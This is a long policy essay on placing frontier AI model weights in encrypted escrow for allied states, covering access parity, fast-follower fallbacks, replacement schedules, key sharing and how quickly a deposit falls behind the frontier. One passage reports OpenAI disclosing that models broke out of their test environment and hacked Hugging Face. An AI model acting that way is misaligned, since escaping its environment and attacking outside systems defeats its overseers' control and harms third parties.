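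A contract with a developer doesn't bind the developer's government. Leicht answered that companies with money in foreign data centres would lobby Washington for exceptions. Reed doubted that lobbying would have much effect, and cited a Wired report that the June directive was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration alleged had ties to China. Anthropic's account mentions only a jailbreak. Leicht called the June episode a red herring because nobody in the United States had Fable 5 either, so the suspension was "perfectly compliant with access parity".

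He is right, which shows how little parity guarantees. If everyone loses a model at once, nobody falls behind American competitors. But a state that had built services on the model would still have lost them, and attackers using Chinese models would have been unaffected.

Commercial parity also leaves out the models that developers give only to governments and selected defenders. Leicht thinks access to these would be harder to negotiate and would depend on shared security standards, probably set by the US government. So the promise he considers realistic is firmer for ordinary business than for national security, even though the need for frontier models is more plausible in national security.

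According to The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026), Anthropic last summer did not give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to its latest model, for the first time. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, said Britain would not get access to things the Americans didn't want it to have.

Leicht also recommends that countries buy from several developers and use software that lets them swap one model for another. Each supplier keeps its own models current, and competition helps against price rises or a shortage at one company. It helps much less against restrictions from Washington, since most of the leading developers are American, and the June restrictions affected both Anthropic and OpenAI. Chatham House describes the opposite course, in which a state commits fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access and lower costs. Such a state would get better terms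 at first, but it would have no alternative if the superpower broke its promise.

### A joint frontier project

Some researchers want middle powers to build frontier models together, because any supplier can refuse them access. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. They argue that a country that can't build its own models has to choose between "dependency and weakness". It can adopt foreign systems, which their owners may restrict, or limit its use of AI and fall behind. They propose that mid-sized economies pool computing power, talent and data.

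*Access is Not Safety*, an essay by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey that Uppsala University published in August 2026, makes the same proposal and adds a concern that no access contract could address. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of their test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. A country that only buys access has no say in how developers train or test such models, whereas members of a partnership would.

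Members would also have guaranteed access to the partnership's own models, which no foreign developer could withdraw. Whether these models stayed near the frontier would depend on money. Abecassis and colleagues think that computing power already built, planned or within reach would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States. Europe could pool its computing power by training one model across several countries' data centres, but nobody has yet shown that the newest techniques for this work at the scale of the largest models.

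Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot*, written days after the June suspension, that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Chips and data centres would take $275–300 billion and staff about $65 billion. Another $80 billion would go on subsidies and compensation to keep the support of voters and member governments, and he describes these payments as "effectively a package of bribes". He calls his figures informed guesses. According to Reed's summary of the interview, Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Even a successful project would need further spending to keep its benefit, because Leicht thinks that having a frontier model "helps for about three months".

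The frontier is moving quickly. The blueprint projected that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Brookings (2026) puts expected capital spending by five American companies at more than $700 billion for 2026, though not all of that is for AI. It advises middle powers, which can't match such sums, to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost.

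Joining the frontier project would also break the agreement that the escrow deposit is meant to support, because a beneficiary state has agreed not to build frontier AI. A state could do both only if the agreement allowed a shared project, such as the jointly trained model that Belfield describes.

Bargaining for access would be a cheaper use of the same coalition. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to *The Moonshot*, the blogger guywj suggests that middle powers first pool what American AI needs from them, including Dutch chip-making machines, South Korean memory chips and Canadian energy. Nobody else can make the Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines, but guywj admits that ASML on its own has given Europe almost no leverage, because Washington can retaliate over security or trade. guywj also warns that AI may split into many specialised models, in which case betting heavily on the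 frontier could be a costly mistake.

### A weaker developer kept in reserve

*Import Imperatives* recommends a fallback below the frontier in case a country is cut off outright. Leicht thinks no country can avoid this risk entirely, but that each can limit the harm with secure data centres for national security work and a "fast follower" in a friendly country. A fast follower is a developer that stays some months behind the frontier by copying what works there. He suggests the French company Mistral as a joint fallback for European allies.

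He later argued against relying on such a developer in *The Moonshot*. If Washington locks the frontier away, he writes, second place is no consolation, and if it doesn't, a country would do better to import the best models. This leaves out the case a fallback is meant for, in which a state builds its systems while access is open and then loses that access. He also grants that fast followers are useful in fields "where the frontier does not matter".

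A government that would accept Mistral as a fallback can't reject a recent deposit merely because it trails the frontier, since Mistral does too. But Mistral can keep improving its model after the cut-off by patching newly discovered jailbreaks, training on more recent data and making the model cheaper to run. A deposited model would need someone else to do that work.

A deposit could still be better than a fast follower's model for a while. *Cut Off* puts fast followers such as DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier. Suppose an allied follower trails by *L* months and the key holders release a deposit that is *a* months old. The deposit falls another month behind the frontier each month, so it beats the follower's model for *L* − *a* months. If the follower is nine months behind and the deposit is three months old, the deposit stays ahead for six months. A year-old deposit would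 be worse than the follower's model from the day of release.

This assumes the follower keeps pace during the cut-off. Leicht doubts it would, because followers learn by studying and distilling the leading models, which they may no longer have access to. If the follower falls a further *g* months behind the frontier each month, the deposit stays ahead for (*L* − *a*)/(1 − *g*) months, which is twelve months instead of six when *g* is one half. If *g* = 1, the follower stops improving and never catches up.

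The beneficiary could also give the released weights to the allied developer, whose engineers could fix faults and adapt the model. American developers would probably object to handing their weights to a competitor, so an agreement might have to limit this work to repairs.

Keeping such a developer in business costs far more than storing an encrypted file. Leicht fears that following the frontier will become more expensive as the frontier itself does, while most of the revenue goes to the leaders. He also warns governments not to prop up a national champion by making firms and ministries use its weaker products. Governments and investors are still funding these developers. Mistral recently raised $3.5 billion for data centres, according to The National. BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports that Canada has taken a stake in the Toronto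 developer Cohere, which is effectively acquiring Germany's Aleph Alpha. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* puts the investment at $1.6 billion, less than a three-hundredth of the price Leicht gives for reaching the frontier.

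## The case for replacing the deposit on a schedule

Whether a deposited model is better than an allied fast follower's can depend on how old the deposit is. The parties can partly control that age by agreeing to re-escrow, which means replacing or adding to the deposit as newer checkpoints come out.

Re-escrow is a middle position between settling for an old model and accepting only the frontier. The beneficiary state would know how old its copy could be if access were cut off, though it would not have parity, since even a new deposit trails the live service a little. The supplier would have to hand over its recent work repeatedly.

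### Software escrow

Companies that depend on other firms' software have dealt with ageing deposits for decades. Typically the vendor gives its source code to an escrow agent, who passes it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Ryan and Sweet (2024), in *Software Escrow*, date the practice to the 1980s and write that agents check whether a deposit is accurate, up to date and possible to redeploy. Both work for SES Secure, which sells software escrow.

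Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020) covers software that the vendor runs on its own servers, so the customer is in much the same position as a state with live access to a model. The vendor must make its first deposit within twenty business days and send a further copy after each new release, but the clause on new releases sets no deadline. A vendor that uses the online upload service must also upload on a schedule that the parties agree on. Without such a schedule, a vendor that deposited its March release in August could plausibly argue that it had kept its promise.

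Unless one party orders and pays for more tests, the escrow agent only checks that it can open the files and that they contain no viruses. If the deposit fails the further tests, the vendor pays for them and has 30 days to send a new deposit. A successful test doesn't guarantee that the software is complete or usable. The vendor promises the customer that the deposit is enough to build, use and support the product, but the agent takes no responsibility if the vendor breaks its promises.

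Neither Ryan and Sweet nor the template gives a figure for how often deposits are out of date, though the 30-day rule suggests that Escrow London expects some to fail. A high failure rate among ordinary software vendors, who mostly have no dispute with their customers, would be a bad sign for an agreement between states.

Ryan and Sweet also consider AI, and argue that escrow of a language model has to include the data as well as the code, which is only partly right. A trained model runs without its training data because what it learned is in the weights, so a beneficiary would need that data only to train a model again. The beneficiary would need any documents or databases that the live service searches while answering, and a government may already own many of these.

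### How the schedule sets the age

Suppose a model is *d* months old when the supplier deposits it, counting from its release, and the supplier replaces the deposit every *T* months. The deposit's age rises from *d* to *d* + *T*, then drops back to *d* at the next replacement. If a cut-off is equally likely to come at any time, the average age when it comes is *d* + *T*/2. Some worked values, in months:

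| Replaced every (*T*) | Age when deposited (*d*) | Range of ages | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 6 to 18 | 12 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 to 13 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 to 9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 |

A beneficiary with the terms in the top row could ask for more frequent replacement (a shorter *T*) or for newer models (a shorter *d*). Cutting *T* from 12 months to 3 lowers the deposit's average age by 4.5 months, and cutting *d* from 6 months to 1 lowers it by 5. The shorter *T* lowers the maximum age by 9 months, while the shorter *d* lowers it by only 5. However, if the supplier insists on holding models back for six months, the deposit will never be younger than that, even with weekly replacement.

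The beneficiary should probably plan for the worst case, because a government that cuts off a state on purpose can do so just before a replacement is due, when the deposit is oldest. The average is a better guide to a cut-off aimed at some other target, as the June suspension was.

Releasing the deposit also takes time. Under the Escrow London template, the vendor has ten business days to dispute the customer's claim, and the agent then has ten more to hand over the files. Waiting the full four weeks would turn a range of 1 to 4 months into roughly 2 to 5. If the vendor objects, an arbitrator must decide, and the template sets no time limit for this.

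Leicht puts a fast follower's lag at six to nine months. With *T* = 12 and *d* = 6, the deposit is ahead of a follower with a nine-month lag for only three months in every twelve, and never ahead of one with a six-month lag. With *T* = 3 and *d* = 1, it is always ahead of both. How much ability a state loses with each month of the deposit's age depends on how fast the frontier moves.

### What should trigger a replacement

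A fixed calendar is the easiest arrangement to police. The key holders can book staff and equipment in advance, and everyone can see on the day if the supplier misses a deposit. But developers don't time their releases to match the calendar. A deposit on 1 June 2026 would have come eight days before the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and on an annual schedule the beneficiary would have waited until the following June to get that model. A supplier could also hold a release back until just after the deposit date, though a developer racing its competitors would lose business by waiting.

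The usual rule in software, a new deposit after each release, avoids this problem but could keep the key holders very busy. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and gave GPT-5.6 to its first customers on 26 June 2026. If it also released every version in between, the key holders would have had to replace the deposit five times in seven and a half months, or about once every six and a half weeks. Smaller and specialised models would add more. A three-month schedule would have required two replacements over the same period.

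The three extra replacements would have improved the deposit only slightly. With *d* at one month, its age would have ranged from 1 to 2.5 months, compared with 1 to 4 on the three-month calendar. A new version came out every month and a half and reached escrow a month after release, so the escrow would have held the previous version two-thirds of the time.

It is also unclear what counts as a release. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went first to about twenty customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported on 4 August that US agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through a hosted service. A supplier that counted from August instead of from the limited release in June would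 gain more than five weeks. An executive order from early June set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. If the government won't allow a deposit until vetting is over, the model will already be some weeks old, so a *d* of one month may be about as low as a beneficiary can expect.

Some changes, such as the new classifier around Fable 5 in July, have no release date. It is also unclear whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, would require one deposit or two.

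A third approach is for the supplier to replace the deposit whenever its current model beats the deposited one by an agreed margin on agreed tests. This comes closest to what the beneficiary cares about, and it would spare the key holders the work of replacing a model for a trivial improvement. But someone independent has to run both models, and the supplier controls access to the newer one. Scores can also change for reasons other than ability. GPT-4's score on a test of prime numbers collapsed in 2023 largely because of a change in how it answered, and a trigger based on that test would have treated the change as a loss of ability. The parties would have to decide whose models to compare, too. If a rival developer has pulled ahead, the deposited model may be far behind the frontier while the supplier has no better model to replace it with.

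The last option is to replace the deposited model when the beneficiary asks. A state that has just finished testing its tax software on the deposited model may not want a new one yet, while a state that has heard of a dangerous new hacking tool may want one immediately. But a state is most likely to ask when it expects trouble, which is when the supplier's government will be least willing to agree. The request could make matters worse if the supplier's government takes it as a sign that the beneficiary is preparing to leave the agreement.

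A fixed schedule with a limited right to request extra deposits looks like the best combination. Scheduled deposits would come every three or four months whether relations were good or bad, so nobody would take one as a sign of how relations stood. The beneficiary might also have one or two extra requests a year for major releases, and could skip a scheduled replacement if it was happy with the model it had. Measuring the gap between the deposited model and the frontier would be more useful for checking the arrangement than for triggering replacements, for instance in a yearly review of whether the interval *T* was short enough.

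### One replacement, step by step

The supplier first has to choose which version to deposit. The simplest rule would be to deposit the most capable model on general sale on a given date, although the wording needs care. The package should also include the serving software, the current classifiers and a smaller model for beneficiaries with modest hardware. Escrow London's deposit form is a useful checklist for the rest, covering the version, the passwords, the hardware and outside software needed, and the names of people who know how the product works.

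Inspectors then have to confirm that the deposited model is the one in service, because a developer could hand over a weaker one. They can check whether two files are identical by comparing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters even one number in a file. But they can only compare the deposit with a file that the developer shows them, and they would have to be sure that this file is the one answering customers. They could also send the same inputs to the deposit and to the live service, from ordinary accounts that the developer can't pick out. Chauvin and colleagues' method of comparing the probabilities a model gives to possible next words would work here if the live service reveals those probabilities. Different chips would cause small differences, so the inspectors would need to agree beforehand how much to tolerate.

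Next comes encryption. The supplier encrypts the files with a new random key and splits the key among the holders. In the best-known method, Shamir's secret sharing, the key is a number, and the supplier draws a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each holder receives one point on the curve. If any three holders are to be able to rebuild the key, the curve is a parabola:

*y* = *key* + *ax* + *bx*²

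Three points determine the parabola and therefore the key. Two points are consistent with every possible key, so two holders learn nothing about it. In practice, the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. For a threshold of *k* holders, the highest power of *x* is *k* − 1. Each deposit needs a new key so that the holders can release one version without opening the others.

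The holders should test the encrypted copy itself, since a fault may arise after the inspectors' checks. Each holder can confirm that its share of the key is consistent with the others without rebuilding the key, but this doesn't show that the file decrypts into a working model. To test that, the holders have to rebuild the key on a machine with no outside connections, load the model and compare its answers with a record from the live service. Afterwards they wipe the machine, and the supplier encrypts the files again under a new key. The full test briefly exposes the weights, so the parties might run it once a year and rely on lighter checks in between.

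If each replacement took a month, the five in the OpenAI example would have occupied the holders for five of the seven and a half months.

The holders should keep the old copy at least until the new one has passed its test, so that a failed replacement doesn't leave the beneficiary with nothing. The beneficiary may also have built its systems on the old version, which is a good reason to keep it longer. But the supplier will want fewer copies in existence, particularly of a model with known jailbreaks. A reasonable compromise is to keep the current version and the one before it.

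The holders can retire an escrowed copy by destroying their shares of its key, which is easier to arrange than finding and deleting every copy of a large file. Retiring a copy this way takes as many holders as blocking a release. But nobody can prove that a holder didn't keep a duplicate share.

### The weights at Los Alamos

There is one public case of a leading developer handing over its weights for use on someone else's isolated computer. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI committed to putting "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 Vox article, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and the weights of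 a newer model, o3, in locked metal briefcases. OpenAI had released o3 to the public the month before, so *d* was about one month.

Only the press account mentions the briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, but did not describe how the weights got there. Vox reports that the laboratory's machines have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI could not update the model remotely.

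It is unclear whether anyone has since replaced o3. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) and *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) both refer to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming a version. The Vox reporter, who visited in January 2026, mentions only o3. This is weak evidence, since a weapons laboratory has no obligation to announce what runs on a classified machine. If Venado was still running o3 when OpenAI published the later statement in July 2026, the model was fifteen months old. By then, OpenAI had begun supplying GPT-5.6 to its first customers.

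So a developer can deliver recent weights quickly and securely when it wants to. But Los Alamos belongs to the developer's own government, and a foreign beneficiary could hardly count on the same treatment. OpenAI also promised a family of models but, at least in the published summary, did not promise updates.

The copy was isolated, but the laboratory's director for high-performance computing told Vox that he was surprised how fast people became dependent on it. Some users then lost their projects because the laboratory moved Venado to the classified network for weapons research, a decision unrelated to OpenAI. A beneficiary that runs a released deposit on a shared machine could face similar choices about who gets to use it.

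Los Alamos also shows how hardware limits the value of a new deposit. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 as the expected dates for full deployment of Venado's successors, whose graphics chips are designed for over twelve times the AI performance of Venado's. Vox reports that supercomputers there now last three to five years. A state that replaces its computers that often but its deposit every three months will eventually hold a model that runs slowly on its machines or doesn't fit on them. The smaller model in the package should still run, but it would be weaker than the one the supplier's other customers use.

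### Why a supplier would delay

A supplier might accept frequent replacement and still want a long *d*. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (September 2026) predicts that Washington will reserve the strongest systems for domestic use and give allies versions that are "delayed, monitored, limited, or revocable". The essay is mostly about hosted models, which the provider and Washington can keep changing after a foreign customer starts using them. It contrasts them with fighter aircraft, which are largely fixed once delivered. A released deposit is more like the aircraft. The supplier can't monitor it or take it back, so the model's age is one of the few things the supplier can still control.

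The developer wants an older model in escrow because of the risks of theft, distillation, misuse and loss of advantage, and a delay reduces some of these risks more than others.

Theft is the most straightforward concern. Every deposit puts another copy of the weights outside the developer's buildings, and a thief who got both the file and enough key shares would gain less from a six-month-old model than from a new one. But more frequent deposits also mean moving and handling the weights more often, so a supplier worried about theft has as much reason to resist a short *T* as a short *d*.

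Delay protects much less against distillation. To copy a model this way, a rival needs large numbers of its answers, and nobody can get answers from an encrypted file. Customers of the live service can already query the newest model. The deposit becomes a risk only after its release from escrow, when the beneficiary can run the model without the developer watching for suspicious use. Even then, a rival with live access to a newer model would have little reason to use the deposit.

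A short delay before the deposit helps limit misuse, because outsiders find many of a model's weaknesses in its first weeks on sale, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and the developer can put the resulting fixes into the deposit. Anthropic's new classifier took only about two weeks to train, which is a reason to wait one month rather than six. A longer wait helps if a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, because defenders can use the extra months to repair the flaws it would find.

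Developers also want to keep control of their safeguards after delivery, even with friendly customers. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon covers cloud deployment only, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. OpenAI keeps running and updating its own classifiers, and it argued that this made its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons easier to enforce. It had sent model weights to Los Alamos the year before, so its policy may depend on the use.

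Preserving an advantage over rivals is more the government's reason for withholding the newest model than the developer's. The Chicago Policy Review essay argues that relative gains matter more against a competitor like China, and that releasing a frontier model worldwide can strengthen the other side. It considers wide distribution of models below the frontier good for the United States, because it spreads American standards, deepens dependence on American platforms and pays for the next generation of models. By this reasoning, Washington should be happy to put last year's model in escrow but reluctant to put in this month's.

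The beneficiary can answer much of this well. A sealed deposit gives nobody any new ability, so it puts the supplier's advantage at risk only if the holders release it. If the release condition is a loss of live access, the supplier's government can usually avoid a release by not cutting the state off. A long delay mostly protects the government's ability to threaten a cut-off, which the agreement is supposed to limit.

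The essay also helps the beneficiary's case by arguing that American leverage lasts only while allies find the terms of dependence credible, and that restrictions that are too broad or unpredictable could push them to build their own models or move closer to China. It expects close allies to negotiate for better models, shorter delays and clearer guarantees against sudden withdrawal, and to accept in return common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on who uses the models and limits on passing them on. A beneficiary could offer the same concessions for a shorter *d*. The security standards would be especially useful because they reduce the risk of theft, which the supplier gives as a reason for delay.

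The two sides could also separate the date of deposit from the date of release. Suppose the supplier deposits a new version every month, when it is one month old, and the holders agree to open each version only once it is six months old. If a cut-off came and the supplier stopped making deposits, the beneficiary would start with a six-month-old model, the same as under a six-month delay. But the sealed versions would keep reaching the agreed age for another five months, so at the end of that time the beneficiary's model would still be six months old, instead of eleven.

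The supplier would have to accept that recent weights were in escrow, and that enough holders acting together could break the rule and open them early. A high threshold would make this less likely, but it would also make a proper release easier to block.

### Shared custody from the start

Delay would matter less if the weights went into shared custody as soon as they existed. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes such a scheme. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies to build the models and would ban frontier training outside the project. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt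 the weights and give each founding member a part, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt the weights. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for this. The stated purpose is to guard against the United States defecting, for example by seizing the data centres once AGI exists.

With nine founding members, any six could decrypt the weights and any four could block decryption. The United States could do neither alone, although it would have 52% of the votes and could win most ordinary decisions. However, another part of the plan requires a two-thirds majority of votes to release weights. The other members would have at most 48%, so the United States could formally veto a release while six of the others could still decrypt the weights. The draft treaty text that accompanies the plan leaves out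 the key-sharing, so it doesn't settle which rule would take precedence.

For the members, *d* would be close to zero, and nobody would need to negotiate replacements, because each new model would start out in shared custody. But the protection covers only stored copies. Data centres have to work with decrypted weights to serve users or train a successor, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Forethought therefore proposes giving leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches for the data centres. The author doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and suggests a milder alternative in which each member owns some of the chips and can destroy its own.

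A private developer could copy part of the scheme by encrypting a duplicate of each model when training ends and splitting the decryption key among the holders. The developer would still have its own working copy, so this would be ordinary escrow with a very short delay, and all the supplier's objections to a short *d* would apply.

The plan offers much less to the states that escrow is meant to reassure. Countries outside the project that agree to stop training frontier models would get a share of the equity, promises that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and cheap but restricted live access. They would hold no part of the key. The author calls the note a work in progress and has since become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

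## How quickly a deposit falls behind

With yearly replacement and a six-month delay, a deposit is between 6 and 18 months old when a cut-off comes. With quarterly replacement and a one-month delay, it is between 1 and 4 months old. How much a beneficiary state gives up at those ages depends mostly on how fast the frontier moves, and partly on what the state could download for free.

### Points on an index

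Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, gives each model a single score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It introduced the index because individual benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, no longer distinguish the leading models once those models all score near the top. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and combines at least four results per model. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models with results on several benchmarks, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

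The scale is arbitrary, so only the gaps between models' scores are meaningful. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch sets GPT-5's score to 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 130 and places every other model relative to them. Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can move an old score by a few points.

The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Before that it rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI calculated both rates from data as of 1 September 2026. Comparing individual models gives a similar current rate. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026. That is a rise of 19 points in sixteen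 and a half months, or just under 14 a year. Measured from GPT-5, whose score is fixed, the rise is just under 15 a year.

At 14 points a year, the beneficiary is 7 to 21 points behind under the yearly schedule and 1 to 5 points behind under the quarterly one. At 15 points a year, the yearly schedule's worst case would be 22.5 points, a difference that hardly matters given the other uncertainties.

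Suppose a cut-off came on 10 December 2026, when Epoch's trend line reaches 169.1. With a yearly deposit, the model the beneficiary got would depend on how recently the supplier had replaced the deposit. It could be as old as o3-pro, released in June 2025, which scores 147.5, or as new as Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, which scores 15 points more at 162.5.

A quarterly schedule keeps a deposit so close to the frontier that the index can barely measure the gap. A four-month-old deposit is fewer than five points behind, while Epoch's 90% range for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points either way. Progress also comes in steps. In Epoch's data, no model beat Fable 5 between its release on 9 June and the end of August, so a copy deposited on launch day would have lost no ground in those twelve weeks. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the copy would immediately have been about 3.5 points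 behind.

An overall score also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra leads overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Lee gives it 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. If software engineering scores rise at the same pace as the whole index, a state with Astra in escrow would have been about two and a half months behind in that field on the day of deposit.

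Points also don't measure finished work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If neither the newest model nor the deposited one can do a job, the beneficiary loses nothing on that job by having the older model.

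### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR gave 170 tasks to people and AI systems and recorded how long the people took. It then fitted a logistic curve for each model to predict the model's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, although the model may need only minutes.

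According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. If so, a deposit that is *a* months behind the frontier can handle tasks 2^(−*a*/4) times as long as those the frontier model can handle, or one eighth as long after a year. The trend since 2019 is slower, with a doubling time of 196 days according to METR (2026). At that pace, a year-old deposit can handle tasks just over a quarter as long.

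| Age of deposit | Index points behind, at 14 a year | Task length as a share of the frontier's, doubling every 4 months | The same, doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 84% | 90% |
| 4 months | 5 | 50% | 65% |
| 6 months | 7 | 35% | 52% |
| 12 months | 14 | 13% | 27% |
| 18 months | 21 | 4% | 14% |

Under the quarterly schedule, the deposit trails the frontier by five index points, which is close to measurement error. It also handles tasks only half as long, which sounds more serious because it is a ratio. If the frontier model handles 32-hour tasks, a four-month-old deposit still handles 16-hour ones, so the state loses only the tasks between those lengths. The deposit's own horizon doesn't shrink. If the supplier keeps replacing it, the horizon of a deposit that is always a year old grows eightfold each year, as the frontier's does.

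These ratios are much less certain than the table makes them look. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't to bracket the model's ability. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks available, too few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's range ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every four months, that range covers almost fifteen months of progress, which is about the difference between a new deposit and one more than a year old.

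Small choices in the analysis also matter more in this region. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. A one-month-old deposit is about 16% behind the frontier, so the correction at its largest exceeded the effect of a month's delay.

Most of the original tasks came from software and research. When METR (2026) repeated the exercise in other domains, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. At four months per doubling, horizons take 21 months to grow 40-fold and 27 months to grow 100-fold. If a state wanted AI to operate old government software through its screens, the kind of task would therefore limit the AI more than the age of the deposit would.

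METR revised the chart in November 2026 to add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, says that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made their fastest gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, so a deposit probably falls behind fastest on those tasks.

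### Whether the pace will hold

Both conversions assume that the frontier keeps moving at its recent speed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study inside Anthropic in which METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems doing AI research. At double the pace, an 18-month-old deposit would be around 42 points behind instead of 21. Anthropic redacted parts of the study, so much of the evidence is not public.

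Epoch's public data show some acceleration. The best score rose about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and about 18 points a year from then until June 2026. The later rate is about 1.4 times the earlier one, near the bottom of METR's range. METR also counted Anthropic's unreleased models, and thezvi concedes that the public models alone would fit a single jump with otherwise steady progress. The difference between released and unreleased models matters for escrow because a supplier would deposit models it has released. If developers keep their best systems in-house for longer, deposits may stay close to what other customers can buy but fall further behind what the developers themselves use.

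Naam, by contrast, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that company data on real work shows much shorter horizons. He writes that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon in OpenAI's internal use grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. This comparison covers a few months at one company, but if it holds more widely, a deposit loses less practical usefulness in a year than its falling score implies.

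A beneficiary can negotiate a schedule without settling this argument, but it should consider which mistake would hurt it more. If it plans for slow ageing and the frontier starts moving twice as fast, replacing the deposit yearly will be at least as bad as replacing it every two years would be today. If it insists on quarterly replacement and progress turns out to be slow, it will have paid for some unnecessary ceremonies.

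### Paying more for the same ability

Over time, an old model comes to cost more to use than newer models that do the same work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI tracked six benchmarks over three years and found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Epoch adds that the fastest falls all came in the most recent year, so they may not last.

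The two teams measured different prices, which probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Epoch recorded the price per million tokens, the word fragments developers charge for, whereas Gundlach and colleagues collected the cost of running benchmarks. Reasoning models write far longer answers than older models, so the price of a token can fall 40-fold without the cost of a finished task falling as much. For a government that wants finished tasks, the lower estimate is the better guide.

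The disagreement turns out to matter little for deciding when a deposit becomes the costlier option. Suppose, with an invented margin, that the supplier charges *m* times what its computing costs, and that the beneficiary can run its own copy at cost. The copy is then cheaper than the live service at first. If the price of equal ability falls by a factor of *P* every year and the copy's running costs stay the same, buying a newer model becomes cheaper after

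log *m* / log *P* years.

With *m* = 2, this comes to about five months at *P* = 5, under four months at *P* = 10, a little over two months at *P* = 40, and about five weeks at *P* = 900. So on any of these estimates, a deposit costs more to run than a newer model of the same ability within half a year. These times would lengthen somewhat as chips get cheaper and the beneficiary's costs fall. But a ministry that leaves its chips idle at night could easily be half as efficient as a commercial host, in which case the deposited copy would never be cheaper than the newer model.

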